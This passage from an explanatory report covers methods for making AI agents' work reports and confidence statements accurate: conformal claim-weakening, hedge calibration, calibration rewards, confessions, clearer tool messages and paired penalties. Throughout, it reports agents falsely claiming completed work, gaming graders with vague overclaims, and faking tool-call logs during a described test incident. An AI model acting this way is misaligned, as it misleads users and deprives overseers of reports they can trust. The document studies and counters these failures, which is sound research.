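Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style instruction on four models. The confidence behind different hedges became more similar in all four, and the measure of spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the concern that such instructions work partly by making models hedge more evenly, but the result doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

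### Making the claim less specific

Instead of attaching a hedge to a doubtful claim, an agent can make a weaker claim and state it firmly. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, turn this into a procedure. Their example is the question "What is the largest US city?", which a model may answer with Los Angeles, New York or Chicago. The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model answer the question many times.
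2. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "New York" and "NYC", and count each group.
3. Start with the most common answer and add the others one group or a few groups at a time, taking those closest in meaning first. This produces a series of sets, each containing the one before it.
4. For each set, have a model write a claim that is true of every answer in the set and false of the rest. "A coastal city" covers Los Angeles and New York but leaves out Chicago.
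5. On questions with known answers, measure how often the claims are true when the set has to cover a given share of the sampled answers. Choose a share that keeps errors below the chosen limit.

The last step makes the method "conformal", a term for techniques that use past cases to guarantee an error rate. The guarantee holds on average, for questions similar to those in the calibration step. It doesn't mean that any particular claim has a 90% chance of being true, and it may fail if the agent moves to a different kind of project.

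The fourth step can also go wrong. For a sample of 53 rewritten claims, an annotator listed the answers that each claim allowed. Of the listed answers, 81% belonged to the intended set, and the lists included 91% of the intended answers. Jiang and colleagues calibrate afterwards partly because of such errors. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model using the method made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions, by answering less specifically.

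To see how the method would apply to test results, suppose a project has 240 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 60 integration tests, which check that the pieces work together. The agent has run 230 of the unit tests, and all passed. Suppose also that the developer has gone back over 1,000 similar jobs, run every test, and counted how often each possible claim was true.

| Claim | Tests it covers | True in past jobs |
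|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | 300 | 82% |
| "The unit tests pass." | 240 | 93% |
| "The tests I ran pass." | 230 | 99.5% |

If the developer wants claims to be true at least 90% of the time, the agent can write "The unit tests pass," but with a 95% target it needs the narrower claim "The tests I ran pass." Even the narrower claim isn't true 100% of the time, because some tests give different results when rerun.

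The number of past jobs also matters. If the middle claim were really true only 90% of the time, it would still appear at least 93% accurate by luck in about 9% of samples of 200 jobs. That is too often for a developer who accepts a 5% risk of being misled. With 1,000 jobs, this would happen in less than one in a thousand samples, so the developer can rely on the figure.

An agent that skipped ten unit tests overclaims when it reports "The unit tests pass," even if such claims are true 93% of the time.

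The weakest claim, "The tests I ran pass", is supported, but the user can't tell whether the agent ran 230 tests or two. An agent with a log can be specific without overclaiming by writing, "230 of the 240 unit tests ran and passed. I did not run the other ten or the 60 integration tests." The conformal method is better suited to outcomes that the agent can't determine from the log. For example, an agent that can't decide which of two functions causes a crash could say firmly that the fault is in the file containing both.

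### If words are too variable to calibrate

These results support a serious objection to verbal hedges. Readers disagree about what "probably" means, the same reader may interpret a hedge differently in another language, and models use hedges inconsistently across tasks. Even if a developer adjusted an agent's "probably" to mean 70% to the average reader, it would still mislead many readers.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, respond by treating the disagreement as part of a hedge's meaning. They describe each hedge by a spread of perceived probabilities, using a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means that readers agree more closely. The standard deviation is

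√[μ(1 − μ) / (α + β + 1)],

where μ is the average. Two hedges can both average 70%, but if α + β is 20 for one and 2 for the other, their standard deviations are 10 and 26 percentage points. A writer who wanted most readers to understand roughly 70% should choose the first.

Yeh and colleagues' system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects the average of that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong. A model then rewrites the answer using hedges whose ratings have a similar average and spread. Across three question sets and five models, they report improvements of up to 58% in calibration and up to 66% in their own measure of how well the expressed confidence fits the outcome. But language models, not people, rated the hedges, so the spread measures how much those models disagree. Human readers may disagree more, or about different phrases.

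A reader can use "about 60%" or "about 78%" to decide whether a 10-minute recheck is worthwhile, but "likely" is too vague for that. Numbers don't help if the model's confidence is wrong, though, and people with little training in statistics often misinterpret them. The climate study suggests giving both a word and a number. An agent that has to guess at the cause of an occasional crash might write, "The timeout is probably the cause (about 70%), because four of the six crashes came right after one." The word keeps the sentence easy to read while the number makes it precise, and the evidence gives the reader a basis for disagreeing.

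For most claims in a work report, the agent can leave out the probability and give only the evidence. Readers don't need a probability scale to interpret "230 of the 240 unit tests ran and passed", and they can check it against the log. It should also be easier to translate accurately than "probably". But the reader has to know what the evidence implies. A user who isn't a programmer may not realize that a test with a mock client shows little about the real program, so the agent should add the consequence in plain words, such as "The program may still hang when you start it."

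## Training and prompting agents to report accurately

Researchers have tried to make agents' reports more faithful by changing what training rewards, asking the agent for a second report, and fixing the tool messages that the agent relies on. But several of their tests measure only overclaims, so an agent that hedged everything could pass.

### Rewarding an honest admission of failure

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. As a remedy, OpenAI in 2025 described training the model on tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting failure. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that earlier models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task".

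Impossible tasks are easy to grade. If a developer removes a database that the task depends on, any report of success is false, so a grader can mark it wrong without inspecting the work. The agent therefore cannot earn a reward by falsely claiming success.

OpenAI's results are encouraging, but they cover only overclaiming, not blanket hedging. OpenAI reported that in conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, deception fell from 4.8% of responses for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning (quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5*). It also reported that when asked about images that did not exist, o3 gave confident, made-up answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 offers its best coding performance yet*).

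A model that replied "I can't see an image" whether or not there was one would score a perfect 0% on that test. Asking some of the questions with their images would reveal the problem. The two models also differ in many ways besides this remedy, so it's unclear from the figures how much of the improvement came from it.

The OverclaimBench results look much worse. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after the remedy, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

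This doesn't show that the remedy had no effect. Smyth and colleagues did not test o3, or a version of GPT-5.6 without the remedy, so there is no rate to compare with. The tasks also differ, because the remedy rewarded models for admitting that they could not do a task, whereas every OverclaimBench job is feasible and the agent falls short because it stops reading. Finally, the 93.6% rate covers only incomplete reviews. Across all 300 reviews, the three models misled the user in 205, or 68%. A remedy that led agents to finish more reviews could lower the 68% without changing the 93.6%.

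Smyth and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both sets of results. If training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, then doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward. The model could learn either habit, and the difference would appear only when the work became long and tedious. Impossible tasks would not correct this. Developers would also need long, feasible tasks that agents sometimes abandon early, and would need to check the logs for what the agents skipped. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training removed misaligned behavior in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

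### Scoring an answer together with its confidence

Most training for reasoning models rewards only right answers, so it encourages guessing just as the benchmarks described earlier do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that also covers how confident the model claims to be. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns

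c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. At a confidence of 0.5, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by setting q equal to p. Its average reward is then p², so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct.

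Suppose a model answers two questions and has a 90% chance of being right on one and a 30% chance on the other.

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 for both | 0.36 |
| 1 for both | 0.20 |
| 0 for both | 0 |

Claiming certainty about both answers cuts the reward by more than half. Reporting 0.6 confidence in both also lowers it, because that is too low for one answer and too high for the other.

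Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They tested it on unmodified HotpotQA questions and six other question sets. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

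| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

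These measures cover both failures, since overconfidence and underconfidence each raise the calibration error, and a model that doubted every answer equally would have an AUC of 0.5. A model trained on right answers alone stated a confidence above 90% almost every time on HotpotQA, which made its confidence as uninformative as the labels in report A of the invoicing example.

RLCR improved discrimination less than it improved calibration. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with the RLCR model's 0.21.

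The improvement also shrank on unfamiliar questions. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, the university's summary of the work, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%. The researchers presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The 90% figure fits the HotpotQA result, but on the other six sets the error fell by just over half compared with ordinary training, to 0.21, which is still a large gap. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, improved less on HotpotQA, from 0.36 to 0.23.

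Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

The correctness term in the reward is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier term, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. A logarithmic score can cause the same collapse even with the correctness term, because its penalty has no upper limit. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, while a model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and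 was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic version worked almost as well as RLCR.

### From one answer to a whole report

RLCR scores a single answer against a known solution. A work report makes many claims, so the grader would again need a fixed list of items to prevent padding. Each item the agent omitted would have to score slightly below 0. An item reported with an honest confidence of p scores p² on average, which is never below 0, so the agent would never do better by omitting it.

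The definition of c would also have to change. RLCR sets c to 1 even for a lucky guess, but in a work report c should be 1 only if the record supports the claim. Otherwise, an agent could be rewarded for an overclaim that happens to be true.

If "verified" counts as a confidence of 1 and "unverified" as 0, report C in the invoicing example would score 6, D would score 3, A would score 2 and B would score 0. Report B scores 0 because each hedge on a supported claim cancels the point for that claim. Report A scores higher than B because the formula penalizes the two errors equally.

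If a developer who especially wants to discourage overclaims tripled the penalty for confidence in unsupported claims, the agent would earn more by understating its confidence. With an 80% chance of being right, it would do best by stating 57%. It is safer to keep the formula as it is and let the user decide, based on the stated confidence, which claims to recheck.

This extension is only a sketch. A grader would also have to convert an agent's hedges into numbers, and any errors in the conversion would affect what the model learns.

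### A second report that earns a reward only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a system message asks the model for a confession after it has answered. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

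*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real offender, the model collects a reward for confessing and keeps what it gained by misbehaving.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts did not match. These labels were a small, false verification report, which the model corrected in its confession by reporting that it had failed to meet the requirement.

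OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them half the time and 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time.

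OpenAI also counts it as an error when the model confesses to a violation it did not commit. These false confessions are a form of underclaiming, but the 4.4% excludes them. Without their rate, a reader can't tell whether training made the model better at recognizing its violations or just more likely to confess. OpenAI describes confession errors as typically benign and mostly due to confusion.

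That confusion limits how much confessions could improve work reports. The agent that tested the OpenCode plugin with a mock client may have believed that the plugin would start, and an agent can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI also acknowledges that confessions don't correct the original answer, so a user who reads only the main report will still be misled.

A reply to *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that when a model confesses nothing and says its work is fine, checking that statement can be as hard as checking the work. The objection is stronger for outcome claims, such as a claim that a fix will work with every old data file, than for action claims, such as a claim that the agent ran a test, which the grader can check in the log.

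### Fixing what tools tell the agent

Sometimes an agent makes a false claim because a tool gave it misleading output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive, used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When the agent searched for documents from 1920, the search tool returned at most 20 of them, with the message "Found 20 document(s)". The agent could see only that message, so it had no way of knowing that the archive had 4,772.

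Jeffries rewrote such messages to include the missing details and gave both versions to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the models' answers contained a false or unsupported claim. Each percentage is based on 120 answers.

| Missing detail | Example | Original wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tool said it had searched the full text but stopped after a million characters. | 100% | 8% |
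| Completeness | The tool reported 20 documents without saying that more matched. | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | The tool estimated a page number and presented it as exact. | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance | The tool did not say that a number identified a document and not a page scan. | 100% | 94% |

Many of the false answers under the original wording were not overclaims by the OverclaimBench definition, because nothing in the agent's own record contradicted them. Jeffries confirmed that a grader comparing the answers with the record would have accepted them. For the first three kinds of detail, AI verifiers accepted prepared false answers all 90 times when shown the original messages and rejected them all 90 times when shown the clear ones.

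Jeffries also tested whether verifiers could catch such errors when given the missing facts. In a sample of false answers about scope and completeness, verifiers with the facts still accepted 61% when asked whether the answer was supported, but none when asked whether it was correct.

Agents did not always preserve clear wording when they rewrote a message. One message labeled "page 8 of 14" as an estimate and then gave a second page number, 149, that came from the same estimate. Some agents reported 149 as definite.

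The provenance cases were harder because the user asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool's message contained only a document number and a link. Only 7 of the 120 answers under the clear wording correctly said that the message gave no scan number. Most of the others gave the document number, or part of the link, as the scan number. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 40 of the 120 answers, so at most 7 of its 40 admitted that the number was missing, even though OpenAI had earlier rewarded models for admitting that a task was impossible. Jeffries concludes that better wording is not enough here and that the software has to check what kind of number it receives.

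The experiment did not measure underclaims. Jeffries accepted a disputed claim if the agent qualified it anywhere in the answer, so an agent that hedged everything would have scored 0% throughout. The clear messages also combined facts with instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term was absent, so it is unclear which part helped. The agents could not run further searches, and all the cases came from faults Jeffries already knew about in one system.

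Still, misleading tool messages seem easy to find. Jeffries wrote a prompt for a coding agent to compare each tool's messages with what the tool's code does. With this prompt, the agent found similar faults in OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source agent systems, and OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted a fix.

### Pairing each penalty with credit

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) examine how to penalize an agent's bad actions without making it passive. Their method keeps the usual reward for completing the task and adds fixed rules that check each action. The agent loses points for breaking a rule, such as by making a change before checking that it is safe, and gains points for the corresponding good action, such as doing the check.

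Penalties for harmful commands reduced violations from 3.71 per run to 0.66 in a test of a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The model had not simply stopped acting, since it took about 13 productive actions per run with the penalties, up from 4 without them. It completed only about a tenth of the tasks in either case.

When Li and Shi trained models with penalties but no task reward, success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. They call this the inaction trap, and keeping the task reward prevents it. In other experiments, removing the credit for good actions made learning slower and less stable, because a model learns only what to avoid from a penalty alone.

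If training only penalizes false claims, an agent can avoid the penalty by hedging everything in its report, just as it could by doing nothing. An agent that loses points for writing "all tests pass" without running the tests should therefore gain points for running them and stating the result plainly. Rewarding task completion alone does not prevent blanket hedging, because an agent can do the work well and then hedge every sentence about it.

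A score for the report can also give the model something to learn from when the task score does not. GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares attempts at the same task. If O is the task score, Φ is the reporting score and β is its weight, the variance of the total reward within a group is

Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times and fails every time. O is then the same for all eight attempts, so the first and last terms are zero and the task score provides no training signal. If four of the reports admit the failure and four claim success, the middle term is nonzero, and training can favor the honest reports.

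If all eight reports claim success, though, they all get the same reporting score too. Li and Shi had this problem with good actions that a model never tried, so they added a few scripted examples early in training. A developer might similarly need to start with some examples of faithful reports.

Li and Shi tested agents' actions, not their reports, so applying their findings to reports is an analogy. They also warn against using a trained model to judge whether an agent followed the rules, because the agent can learn to fool the judge.

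### What an agent learns from an imperfect detector

That warning matters for work reports because fixed rules can't determine whether most outcome claims are true. A developer who wants to reward accurate claims will probably need a model such as FaithDetector, which caught about 87% of the overclaims in its test. Training could make such a detector much less effective.

Suppose a detector catches 87 out of 100 overclaims. Ninety are blunt, such as "all tests pass" when no tests ran, and the detector catches 85 of these. The other ten are vague, such as "date handling is now much more robust", and it catches only 2. If the agent earns 1 point for an undetected overclaim and loses 3 for a detected one, it loses 2.8 points on average for a blunt overclaim and gains 0.2 for a vague one. Training would then teach the agent to replace blunt overclaims with vague ones. The developer would see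 fewer detections and might conclude that the reports had improved, although the detector would be catching only 20% of overclaims.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to exploit graders this way. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate.

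Agents may also tamper with their logs. Smyth and colleagues describe an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some agents expected a grader to inspect their logs and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A grader that relies on the log will accept any report that matches a faked entry, so developers should have the tools write the log somewhere the agent can't change it.

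OpenAI's work on confessions provides some evidence in the other direction. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, and a stronger evaluator rated them as getting worse. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI attributes this to the truth usually being easier to tell than a consistent story that will fool the grader.

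The result comes from a small experiment, and a model that confessed every time would also admit all its violations. The result also depends on keeping the reward for confessions separate from the reward for the main answer. If a developer used confessions to lower the main answer's score, training would discourage the model from confessing.

Developers can test for evasion by keeping a second detector, or a sample of human checks, out of training. If the training detector finds fewer overclaims but the held-out check does not, the agent has probably learned to evade the training detector. This comparison won't reveal blanket hedging, because neither check flags an agent that marks every claim as unverified. To catch that, developers also have to count how many supported claims the agent hedges before and after training.
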